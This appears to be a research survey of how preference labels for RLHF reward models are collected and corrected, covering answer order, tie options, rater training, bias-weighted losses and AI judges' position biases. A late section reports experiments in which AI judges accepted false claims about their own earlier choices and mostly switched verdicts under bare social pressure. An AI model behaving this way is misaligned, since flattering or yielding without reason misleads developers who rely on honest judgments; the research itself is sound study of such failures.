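Developers can reduce some of these effects by changing how they collect labels. Randomizing the order of answers turns a consistent bias toward one position into random error, which does fairly little harm to a reward model. Changing the question, the options or the raters' training has less predictable results, because each change can introduce a new effect.

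### Randomizing positions and item order

Shuffling the order of the answers takes almost no effort, and it stops position from favoring one kind of answer as long as coming first helps every kind equally. If the software also records the positions, the developer can check this by comparing how often the first answer wins in pairs of long answers and in pairs of short ones. A clear difference would mean that shuffling alone leaves a bias related to length.

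The order of the items needs more care because, as Mathur and colleagues explain, crowdsourcing organizers usually shuffle each batch once and show everyone the same order. In one of their datasets, at least 15 people scored each batch of 100 translations for how well they preserved the meaning. Translations that followed a good translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging 15 people's scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had just read the same translation.

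Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each person, so that the same translation follows a good one for some people and a bad one for others. They did not test this remedy, but it relies on the same principle as shuffling answer positions. Among the more careful workers, the previous item had the most influence in the first third of a batch and the least in the last third, so starting with a few practice items that the developer later discards might also help.

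Random order conflicts with active learning, in which software chooses the next item to label according to what would help the model most. Beck and colleagues still recommend random order until researchers better understand what causes order effects.

Giving each rater a different item order helps most when developers build preference pairs from answers that were scored individually. When raters choose between two answers, randomizing which side each answer appears on already turns a habit of alternating between sides into noise.

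### Checking raters with repeats, test questions and pay

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some items exactly and rewording others to measure how stable the answers are. This works better for describing a whole dataset than for judging one rater. If a rater truly agrees with their own earlier choices 80% of the time, the rate measured over 30 repeated pairs could easily fall between 66% and 94%.

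Mathur and colleagues' translation data came from a project with a more demanding check on its workers. Each batch of 100 contained 70 machine translations, 10 repeats, 10 deliberately damaged versions and 10 translations by a human expert. The organizers rejected workers whose scores were clearly poor and graded the rest by whether their scores differed less between repeats than between a translation and its damaged version. This compares each worker's inconsistency with their ability to notice a real difference in quality.

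The check also rejected the workers most affected by order. The previous item's score influenced their next score about six times as strongly as it did among the best workers. But the check took up 30% of the labels. Screening can also change the majority verdict as well as reduce noise. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, excluding inconsistent raters changed many majority verdicts about harm.

Liu and colleagues propose hiding test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and paying a bonus to raters who do well on them. They argue that a test question needs a clear answer and should look like any other item. An instruction such as "Please select the first option" has a clear answer, but raters can spot it easily.

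Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of test question, one of them realistic, with 90 people recruited online. People who answered every test question correctly were also more accurate on the ordinary pairs than people who missed one, and this gap was larger with the realistic questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that realistic questions influence behavior more strongly, but their result shows more directly that these questions are better at identifying careful raters. They would have needed a group that expected no test to find out whether the questions make people more careful. They also did not train reward models on the labels.

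Their theory gives a reason to expect only limited benefit from bonuses. If raters' effort stayed the same, adding test questions would quickly make the result almost certain. But raters who understand the system can reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass, which leaves more of the outcome to chance. With n test questions, the variance of the outcome then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 questions to 100 would cut it by a little under 60%.

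Liu and colleagues test raters on the pairs where an existing reward model is most confident, which could introduce a bias. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with people on more than 90% of these pairs. But if the model is confident partly because one answer is longer, the test will favor raters who prefer long answers. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the selected pairs, which would help if the experts look for this problem.

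Even a well-chosen test mainly helps with carelessness. The wording of the question still affects careful raters' answers, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's students reversed their preferences even when playing for real money.

### Letting raters decline to choose

Many rating pages require a choice even when the rater sees no difference. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) gave raters an eight-point scale and told them to pick 4 or 5 for ties, with 4 meaning a slight preference for A and 5 a slight preference for B. If the developer later reduces the scale to a binary label, each tie becomes a vote for A or B, and a rater who always picks 4 for ties votes for A in every one of them.

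In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. The raters could choose one answer or say "both are good" or "both are bad". In 25% of pairs, the majority called both answers bad, and in another 25%, the majority preferred the answer that the original rater had rejected.

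In one example from Yeh and colleagues, a user planning to rob a neighbor's house asks whether to go late at night, and both answers help with the plan. The original rater had to choose one, so training on this pair raises the score of an answer that assists a burglary. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the extra options make feedback more reliable. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that forced choices can hide bad answers, because no comparison group labeled the same pairs without the extra options. Three specialists who knew the dataset well may also judge differently from ordinary raters.

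A forced choice does limited harm if raters break ties at random, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes. One extension of the Bradley–Terry model, called the Rao–Kupper model, includes ties:

P(A wins) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + θ)

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^Δ)

Here Δ is A's lead in score, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. When θ is 2, raters call a third of equally good pairs ties. If A leads by one point, A wins 57.6% of comparisons, B wins 15.5%, and 26.9% are ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives A 71% of the votes, so an ordinary reward model learns a lead of about 0.9 instead of 1.

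The harm is greater if raters break ties on a minor difference, such as length. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters give 70% of their ties to the longer one. The longer answer then wins 56.7% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.27 points higher. A tie option would remove this bias, as long as raters used it.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% among well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, with more frequent ties between closely matched models. Developers who discard ties lose evidence that some answers are about equally good.

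Keeping tied pairs in the training data requires a different training formula. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two versions of direct preference optimization that include the probability of a tie. In tests on translation and summarization, adding tied pairs lowered performance with the ordinary method but not with either of these versions.

"Both are bad" is harder to use, because the Bradley–Terry loss cannot represent that both scores should be low. A developer who drops 25% of pairs for this reason has to buy a third more to keep the same number. The option also creates a new kind of disagreement, in which one rater might call two weak answers bad while another calls one of them slightly better. Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% of the disagreements they examined to such differences in threshold.

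### Splitting the judgment

Asking raters separate questions about accuracy, tone and safety makes the result depend less on whichever quality stands out to them. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for example, instructs raters to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety. A bare refusal of a dangerous request would normally score 0 for helpfulness, so the developer must decide how much weight to give the safety score relative to the helpfulness score.

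Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested whether judging each feature separately leads to better reward models. They gave 36 people formulas for how tasty different mushrooms were and asked each person to make 30 comparisons. One group of 12 chose only between whole mushrooms. A second group also compared each feature, such as color or smell. The third did both and described in words which features had mattered.

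With the same number of comparisons, reward models were more accurate when people also named the features behind their choices, especially when only a few of the six features affected the score. Part of the gain came from assuming that features people did not mention were irrelevant. If someone chose a mushroom for its color, Peng and colleagues could swap the two mushrooms' weights and keep the same label, which taught the model to ignore weight.

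A developer could try the same with text. If a rater chose an answer for its accuracy, the developer could rewrite the pair so that the other answer is longer, then keep the label. Peng and colleagues warn that such swaps may be difficult with text. The method also relies on people's accounts of why they chose, which may be wrong, as with the shoppers who denied that position had influenced them. However, if length influenced a rater who did not mention it, the swap would weaken that influence, which may be what the developer wants.

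It is unclear how much extra effort these methods require. People who compared every feature found the task harder and took longer than people who chose only between mushrooms. People who compared every feature and also wrote descriptions had even more to do, but they did not find the task significantly harder or take significantly longer than those who chose only between mushrooms. Each group had 12 people, so this odd result may be due to chance.

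The mushroom task also suited splitting the judgment into separate questions unusually well, because each score was a sum of separate features and participants knew the formula. By contrast, someone reading a condolence message may care about how its warmth and honesty fit together. Asking separate questions can also change the labels, as Balagopalan and colleagues found with dress codes and school meals.

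### Written criteria and the rater's role

Written criteria can define a word like "helpful" before rating begins. Yeh and colleagues traced 29% of the disagreements they examined to different criteria. In one case, a user wanted a program that reads books aloud. One answer was a question about the user's budget, and the other suggested a program. The choice depended on whether the rater valued a precise answer or a quick one, which a sentence in the instructions could have settled.

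The criteria also indicate whose judgment raters should give. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: applying the developer's standards to new cases, providing evidence about facts or public opinion, and helping decide how the system should behave as representatives of the public. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the first role, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" the second, and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" the third. The same person could reasonably answer the three questions differently.

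The raters' role affects which quality checks make sense. If raters are applying the developer's standards, it makes sense to test them against the developer's own answers, and high agreement between them is a good sign. High agreement is also a good sign on questions of fact. But if raters represent a divided public, their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn. Lambert's 2023 instructions defined the more helpful answer as the one "you personally find more useful". Paying raters to match known answers to that question would encourage them to report someone else's preference.

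Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing the raters' role for each one. A developer might use experts for medical accuracy and a representative sample for offensiveness. The argument is persuasive, but Coyne presents no experiment showing that this approach leads to better models.

Written criteria, like the wording of the question, can push every rater in the same direction. Telling raters what their labels are for can also change how they label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and others in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes set aside their own judgment to teach it a norm.

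### Showing raters the figures and training them

The strongest experimental results come from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' computer game, in which people compare two short stretches of driving. In one experiment, 39 people saw the points gained along each path, 43 saw how far each path's moves fell short of the best available ones, and a control group of 42 saw no number. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but the choices of both groups that saw them shifted significantly toward the measure displayed.

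The rewards learned from these choices also led to nearly optimal driving more often than those from the control group, except that one group only matched the control group with the largest training sets. The researchers could calculate the figures because they invented the scoring. A developer has no such formula for a good answer, but could display something more limited, such as the result of a fact-check. Raters might then give it too much weight.

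In a second experiment, the researchers taught each group of ten people to calculate one of the figures, gave them practice with feedback, and then had them choose without seeing any numbers. Choices again moved significantly toward the standard each group had learned, but the researchers had also changed the question to match the training, so the effects of the training and the question are hard to separate.

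Better-matched choices did not always produce a better reward. Training people to judge the quality of decisions improved the learned reward, but training them to count points led to comparatively poor results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor results to a problem with recovering the reward from choices based on points, yet they say in their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards. Developers therefore need both raters who follow instructions well and labels that contain the information the training method requires.

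Language-model raters judge new prompts, so their training has to carry over to new material. In a third experiment, also with ten people per group, the researchers trained participants on the driving game and then tested them on a spaceship game with different scoring. People who had learned to count points continued to do so, but those who had learned to judge decisions did not move toward that standard in the new game. They reported more trouble concentrating, so the training may have tired them. The control group was also fairly close to the standard already, which left less room to improve.

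The rewards learned from both trained groups' choices were still better than those learned from the control group's choices. This is puzzling because one trained group's choices had not moved toward the intended standard. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the study had so few participants and no statistical test of the learned rewards.

### When steering raters is framing

Choosing a question because it moves raters toward a particular standard is itself a use of framing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend this by saying that they do not try to change what people value, only how people use those values when comparing two options. They give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. The same person can believe both, and so can answer a question about outcomes differently from a question about decisions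 without changing their mind.

This defense works well in the game, where everyone had learned the same scoring before answering. It works less well when people form a preference while answering, because a question that emphasizes warmth may help create the preference it records.

The researchers also suggest collecting several datasets with different questions and learning from all of them. The wording would vary within the data, so a statistical model could separate its effect from that of quality.

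### Testing a question before using it

The size of a randomized test of two question wordings depends on the shift the developer wants to detect. Suppose the developer collects pairs in which one answer is clearly warmer, and expects raters to choose it 50% of the time under one wording and 55% under the other. The number of comparisons needed under each wording is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

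The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists. The square brackets contain the random variation in the choices, and 0.05 is the size of the shift. Detecting a shift half as large, from 50% to 52.5%, would take about 6,260 comparisons per wording. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that telling nearly equal models apart takes thousands of judgments, however the evaluators count ties.

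This formula assumes that every choice is independent. In practice, some raters like warm answers more than others, so 50 choices by one person contain less information than 50 choices by different people. If each rater makes m choices and the correlation between one rater's choices is ρ, the developer has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 choices per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, and the test needs about 5,400 comparisons from 108 raters under each wording. With 10 choices per rater, it needs only about 2,260 comparisons, but from 226 raters. The better option depends on whether recruiting raters or collecting labels costs more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' small comparisons of questions could easily have missed a shift of this size.

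Each rater could instead answer both wordings of the question, in separate blocks and in random order. A rater's general taste for warm answers would then affect both wordings equally, so the test would need fewer raters. But the first wording might influence how raters answer the second.

The test could fit into an ordinary contract. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes vendors delivering labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and developers expect to discard more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. Running the test then would let the developer choose a wording before the most valuable batches arrive. The test won't establish which wording is right, so the developer still has to decide which judgment the system should learn.

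### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check these design decisions only if developers publish them. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments. They also compare it to content moderation, because it determines what a system may produce. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards in several ways, including how developers define the population that raters represent and whether the questions measure what they are meant to.

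They also examined OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onward. They conclude that current disclosure about RLHF is too limited for people with different values to evaluate the finished systems. Limited disclosure doesn't show that a developer's private methods are poor, since a company may shuffle its answers and test its questions carefully without publishing either fact.

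Public datasets only partly document how their preferences were collected. Lambert's 2023 instructions contain the exact question and scale, and Lambert notes that OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. But the Anthropic dataset that Yeh and colleagues relabeled stores each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, without recording which one the rater saw first. HelpSteer2-Preference does report results by answer position.

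Beck and colleagues could estimate order effects in tweet labels because the dataset recorded the order of the tweets. They recommend that researchers document their collection methods thoroughly. For preference data, a useful record would include the question, the instructions, the answer options, the position of each answer, the order of the items and an anonymous identifier for each rater. Most of this already exists in the rating software, so saving it would take little work. Publishing it, however, may reveal information that developers consider commercially valuable.

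### Comparing the designs

An asterisk marks designs that improved labels, or identified better ones, but that nobody appears to have tested by training a reward model.

| Design | Effect addressed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer position | Position effects | Strong, if position helps all kinds of answer equally |
| Separate item order for each rater | Sequence effects | Moderate: the problem is well measured, and the remedy follows from its cause |
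| Repeated and damaged items* | Carelessness and some sequence effects | Moderate: rejected workers were much more influenced by the previous item |
| Reworded items | Sensitivity to wording | Weak: they can detect instability but do not remove it |
| Realistic test questions* | Carelessness | Limited: one experiment with 90 people |
| Bonus pay | Low effort | Weak: mostly theoretical |
| Tie option | Forced choices between equal answers | Moderate: theory, and tests of training methods that use ties |
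| "Both good" and "both bad" options | Forced choices that hide quality | Weak: 160 pairs, three raters and no comparison group |
| Separate questions or features | One quality dominating the choice | Moderate in simple tasks, where reward models improved |
| Written criteria | Different readings of the question | Weak: plausible, but without a direct comparison |
| Displayed figures | Raters applying different standards | Strong in a computer game, but hard to apply to language models |
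| Rater training | Raters applying different standards | Mixed: choices improved, but learned rewards and transfer did not always |
| Random assignment to two questions | Wording effects | Strong for detecting an effect, but the developer must still choose a question |

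## Correcting labels after collection, and using AI judges instead of people

After raters have finished, a developer can still change how much each choice counts in training. Some corrections estimate one known effect and remove it, while others use an AI model to decide which choices look unreliable. A developer can also replace the human raters with an AI model that judges the answers.

### Estimating the position effect

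The best-understood correction adds the position bonus b from earlier to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates it along with the scores. An answer's log-odds of winning rise by b when it comes first and fall by b when it comes second. *DIAL*, a method that combines verdicts from AI judges with a smaller number of human ones, comes with a proof of how the order must vary for this correction to work. If comparisons link all the answers, showing one pair in both orders is enough, because b is half the difference between an answer's log-odds of winning when it comes first and when it comes second. A loop of comparisons can also be enough. If raters see X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, the three score differences add up to zero, so the three log-odds of the first answer winning add up to 3b.

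The correction fails if one system's answers always come first. Reward-model data pose another problem, because most answers appear in only one pair, so the comparisons form no loops. A reward model can still separate position from quality because it scores answers by features that recur across many pairs. This requires that the developer recorded the order and that the order is not fully determined by those features.

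Averaging each pair's results over both orders is simpler, but it does not recover the same scores when the position effect is large. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports fitted position terms for three AI judges: −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative number means the judge favors the second answer. Suppose a judge's position term is −2.35, and that X leads Y by one point and Y leads Z by one point. The averaged results imply that X leads Y by 0.35 and Y leads Z by 0.35, which would put X ahead of Z by 0.70. But the averaged result for X and Z implies a lead of 0.85, so no single set of scores fits all three pairs.

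Arnaudo and colleagues show that if the order is random, a small error in b barely changes the scores once there are many comparisons. Including b is more useful when one order is much more common than the other. In tests with five AI judges, *DIAL* predicted human choices about as well when only 5% of comparisons used the reverse order, while a simpler fit that ignored order became much worse.

Using a single b also means assuming that coming first helps every answer equally. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes AI judges for which this was false. When both answers were identical plain text, the judges always called a tie, in either order. When one answer displayed citations, the order affected the verdict.

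The earlier example of a long and a short answer shows why this is hard to fix. The two were equally good, but coming first helped the long answer more, so it won 77% of the time when first and 40% when second. The percentages would be exactly the same if the long answer were really better by 0.4 and either answer gained 0.8 from coming first. A model with one position term will therefore rate the long answer as better, and more data of the same kind cannot reveal the error.

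### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues try to correct many biases at once by giving each choice its own weight. First, an AI judge estimates D, the chance that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula then turns D into a weight:

w = logistic(k(θ − D))

Here logistic is the function written as σ elsewhere, θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice with D at 0.3 gets a weight of 0.95 and one with D at 0.5 gets 0.05. Finally, the weight enters the reward model's loss:

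−log σ(w × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. Ordinary training scores the correct answer 1.1 points lower than the biased one. If D is 0.5 for each biased choice and 0.3 for the correct one, the weighted loss is lowest when the correct answer is about 2.6 points ahead, so a modest difference in the judge's D values is enough to overturn a three-to-one majority.

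The estimate D concerns the answer the rater chose, which matters because some raters answer correctly even when the question invites bias. In a well-known problem, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. A rater who gets this right provides unusually good evidence, and distrusting every answer to the question would waste it. On a small dataset of such problems, judging only the chosen answer gave 54.6% correct answers after training, compared with 9.4% when judging only whether the situation invited bias, which was about the same as no correction.

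For the main experiment, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 of the management decisions that Malberg and colleagues had written to test language models for bias. They treated the least biased option as correct and the most biased one as the error, then simulated raters who chose the error a fixed share of the time. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model that had previously answered 42.4% of the questions correctly.

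| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers after ordinary training | Correct answers after weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When only a quarter of the labels were correct and the rest favored the biased answer, ordinary training produced a model far less accurate than the labels. This fits the earlier account of how training enlarges a lead. The penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of only 0.04, so a lead of 1.1 points would make the ideal policy choose the biased answer almost every time.

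In the first row of the table, there is one biased choice for every correct one, so the simulated labels cancel out and contain no information about which answer is better. Anything the weighted method learned in that condition must have come from the AI judge. The judge identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time, and the trained model was right 82.7% of the time. The method had effectively replaced the raters with the judge. Horter and colleagues compared the weighted method with fixed and random weights, but did not report training on the judge's verdicts alone, which would have shown what the labels added.

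Success also depended on how accurate the judge was for each type of bias. For the 21 types on which it was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues describe the method as fairly insensitive to the judge's mistakes, because the weights still did more good than harm on average with random error added to the judge's scores. But they calculated this from the weights without training new models, so the differences between types of bias are better evidence of how much the judge's accuracy matters.

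The method also needed some correct answers. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ by checking how well the weights separated correct from biased choices. They also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its scores for those types. A developer with real ratings of tone or tact would have no correct answers to use in either step. The experiment shows that weighting can make training work despite a known error that an AI model can recognize, but it did not test the method on choices made by people.

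### Prospect theory in the training loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, the account of gains and losses that Tversky and Kahneman used to explain the disease problem. In the theory's standard form, people feel a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as a gain of the same size. *KTO* builds a similar pattern into the training objective and does not try to identify which labels that pattern has distorted.

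Their method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, trains the policy on single answers labeled good or bad. For each answer, r is the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is to give it than the starting model was. The reference point z is the average r of the policy's own answers. Training then tries to increase these values:

value of a good answer = σ(c(r − z))

value of a bad answer = σ(c(z − r))

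The constant c sets the steepness of the curve. As in prospect theory, each further step away from the reference point counts for less. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the method matched or beat direct preference optimization in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even when they created its labels by splitting preference pairs into good and bad answers.

This success is weak evidence that the method captures how people value answers. By default, the method weights good and bad answers equally, without any loss aversion. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, which is close to the loss aversion measured in people, the model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. Giving good answers twice the weight of bad ones lowered the score to 45.3%.

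The curve offers some protection against labeling mistakes. It is nearly flat at both ends, so an answer labeled good has almost no influence if the policy has become very unlikely to give it. This helps when the label is wrong, but it also means that good answers that are hard to learn have little influence.

The two methods can also differ when labels contradict each other. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, and the penalty weight is 0.1. Direct preference optimization can still leave the policy more likely to give B if the starting model was at least 58 times as likely to give B as A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an update with their method moves the policy toward the majority's answer. This is useful when the minority made random errors. But when a rating question has pushed most raters toward warmth, the developer may want to resist the majority's answer, and the method can't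 identify these cases.

### Why every correction needs an assumption

The long and short answers illustrate a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behavior as the product of two hidden things, what the person wants and how they act on it, including any biases. They prove that observing behavior alone is not enough to separate the two.

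Suppose a rater always picks the warmer answer. They may want warmth and choose perfectly, want coldness but always choose the opposite, or have no preference and pick warm answers out of habit. All three explanations predict every choice correctly, so collecting more choices would not show which is right. The problem remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

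When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that it does not help here. The three explanations above are all very short because they need little beyond a description of the behavior, while a realistic explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a set of preferences from its opposite, because reversing both the person's wants and their way of pursuing them adds almost nothing to the program.

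The argument is incomplete because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann give informal reasons, not a proof, that realistic explanations are more complex. But their main conclusion does not depend on either point. To call any choice a mistake, a developer needs a "normative assumption", a belief about what people want or how they reason that cannot be inferred from the choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must already share many of these assumptions.

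Corrections therefore differ in how easy their assumptions are to accept. Adding a position term assumes that an answer is no better for being on the left, which hardly anyone would dispute. Horter and colleagues rely on an answer key and on an AI model's judgment of what counts as bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses a benchmark as its standard. Its method estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's errors on different parts of the benchmark, then calculates the weights that should reduce the model's reliance on surface cues. Those cues do predict which answers people chose in the original data, so the decision to reduce their influence comes from outside the data.

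Asking raters which of their choices were mistakes does not avoid order effects. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions, as one would expect if people form some preferences while answering.

### The charge of paternalism

If an AI model can override people's choices, the developer may end up training on the model's judgments of what people should want. Horter and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-established experiments have found that people choose less rationally. They also argue that passing these errors on to an AI system would harm the people who later rely on its advice.

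The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where the popular answer is impossible. It is less convincing for some of the management decisions, because their biases include a preference for the status quo, which a cautious manager might defend with good reasons. The formula also lowers the weight of any choice the AI judge rates as suspicious, whether or not psychologists have studied anything like it. If the judge treated a liking for warm answers as irrational, the formula could remove that preference from the data without anyone noticing.

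A developer could reduce the problem by returning suspicious choices to the raters with an explanation and letting them decide again. In a 1974 experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, and some participants changed their minds. Raters would still make the final choice, but the explanation could sway it just as the original question swayed the first.

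### AI judges and the order of answers

Replacing people with AI judges avoids fatigue and memory lapses, but not position effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and had four models judge every pair of summaries in both orders. They made the summaries nearly equal in length so that length would not decide the result.

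When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, close to the 50% expected from random choice, but its reversals showed a strong position bias. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first both times in 52% of pairs, and whichever came second both times in only 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it favored the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned toward the summary next to the article, so the direction of a position effect can depend on the prompt as well as the judge.

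These rates are probably higher than is typical for AI judges, because the summaries were similar and two of the four judges were small, cheap models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each chose the first answer between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, while the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away from 50%. But a judge that chooses the first answer half the time can still change many verdicts when the answers are swapped, if the changes go in both directions. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found only a moderate average lean toward the first answer, but just 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after a swap.

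Zarei and colleagues also let the judges call a pair equal. On its own, this increased disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight combinations, partly because some judges called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option for only one pair in 1,200 when the article came first, but its disagreement still rose from 53% to 70%, so merely having the option changed its choices.

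Combining several changes worked better. When the judges considered four criteria separately, wrote an analysis before each verdict and could call a tie, disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when they considered the same criteria without the analysis or the tie option. But much of this consistency came from ties. The judges called the pair equal in both orders 51% to 67% of the time, and picked the same winner in both orders only 9% to 29% of the time. Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgments, so their results cannot show whether people would also have found these summaries equally good.

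### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Wu gave fifteen AI judges a version of the test in which people had failed to notice that their choices were switched. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. The next message calmly thanked the judge for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked for more detail.

Nine of the fifteen judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In a separate pilot, DeepSeek-V3 objected to 99 of 100 such statements, but in one case it called an answer "unhelpful and repetitive" and then, after the false statement, praised the same answer for being direct. Human participants had missed 91% of their switches, but the comparison favors the models because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation, while the participants saw only the switched answer.

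Wu then repeated the test without the reasons, leaving only the letter of the chosen answer in the conversation. Four judges became significantly more likely to accept the false statement, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still objected almost every time. Some judges therefore seem to detect the error mainly by comparing the statement with their own earlier text.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message correctly stated the judge's choice but said, without giving an argument, that the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider. Among the thirteen judges that received the correct version of this test, the median rate of switching to the other answer was 91.4%.

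As in the human experiment, the judges made their choices before the misleading message arrived, so the results do not show that the original labels were wrong. They are more relevant to systems in which judges discuss their verdicts or see a user's opinion. A developer can avoid most of the risk by recording the first verdict and keeping other opinions out of the prompt.

### What asking in both orders leaves uncorrected

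Having each pair judged in both orders is much cheaper with AI models than with people. A second human judgment costs about as much as the first, and the rater may remember the pair. An AI model can judge the swapped pair in a new session, without seeing its first verdict, for the price of another request. The developer then has verdicts in both orders for every pair, which is the simplest data for estimating a position term. The developer can also treat a pair as a tie if the preferred response changes when the order is swapped.

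Other biases stay the same when the answers swap places. In *PRIMEAPE*, AI judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people judging the same pairs. Some judges also favored answers from related models, and GPT-5 favored those from the older GPT-4 by 11 percentage points. A judge that favors bold text will favor it in either position, and instructions that emphasize thoroughness do so in both orders. Collecting more judgments from the same model doesn't average these biases out, because the judgments share them.

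Removing an order effect may not bring a judge closer to human opinion either. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied judges that score one answer by choosing from a list of described grades. Some judges favored the first grade on the list and others the last. Averaging over different orders of the list removed this tendency, but agreement with human scores clearly improved mainly for the judges that had been strongly biased. Changing the order of the grades changed which answer scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts, so the effect still matters for best-of-n.

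*DIAL* adjusts the AI judges' combined ranking to fit a small set of human comparisons. To rank 20 systems from human choices alone, a developer has to estimate 19 score differences. If people and AI judges agree on the ranking and differ only in how strong their preferences are, the developer has to estimate only one number, and the expected error from limited human data is 19 times smaller. If they disagree on the ranking, estimating only one number leaves an error that more human data won't remove. *DIAL* therefore also has a version that gives the human choices more influence when they conflict with the AI judges.

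*DIAL* uses human choices as the standard but fits a position term only for the AI judges, so it relies on whoever collected the human choices to have shuffled the answers. It also does not account for how the wording of the question may have affected those choices.
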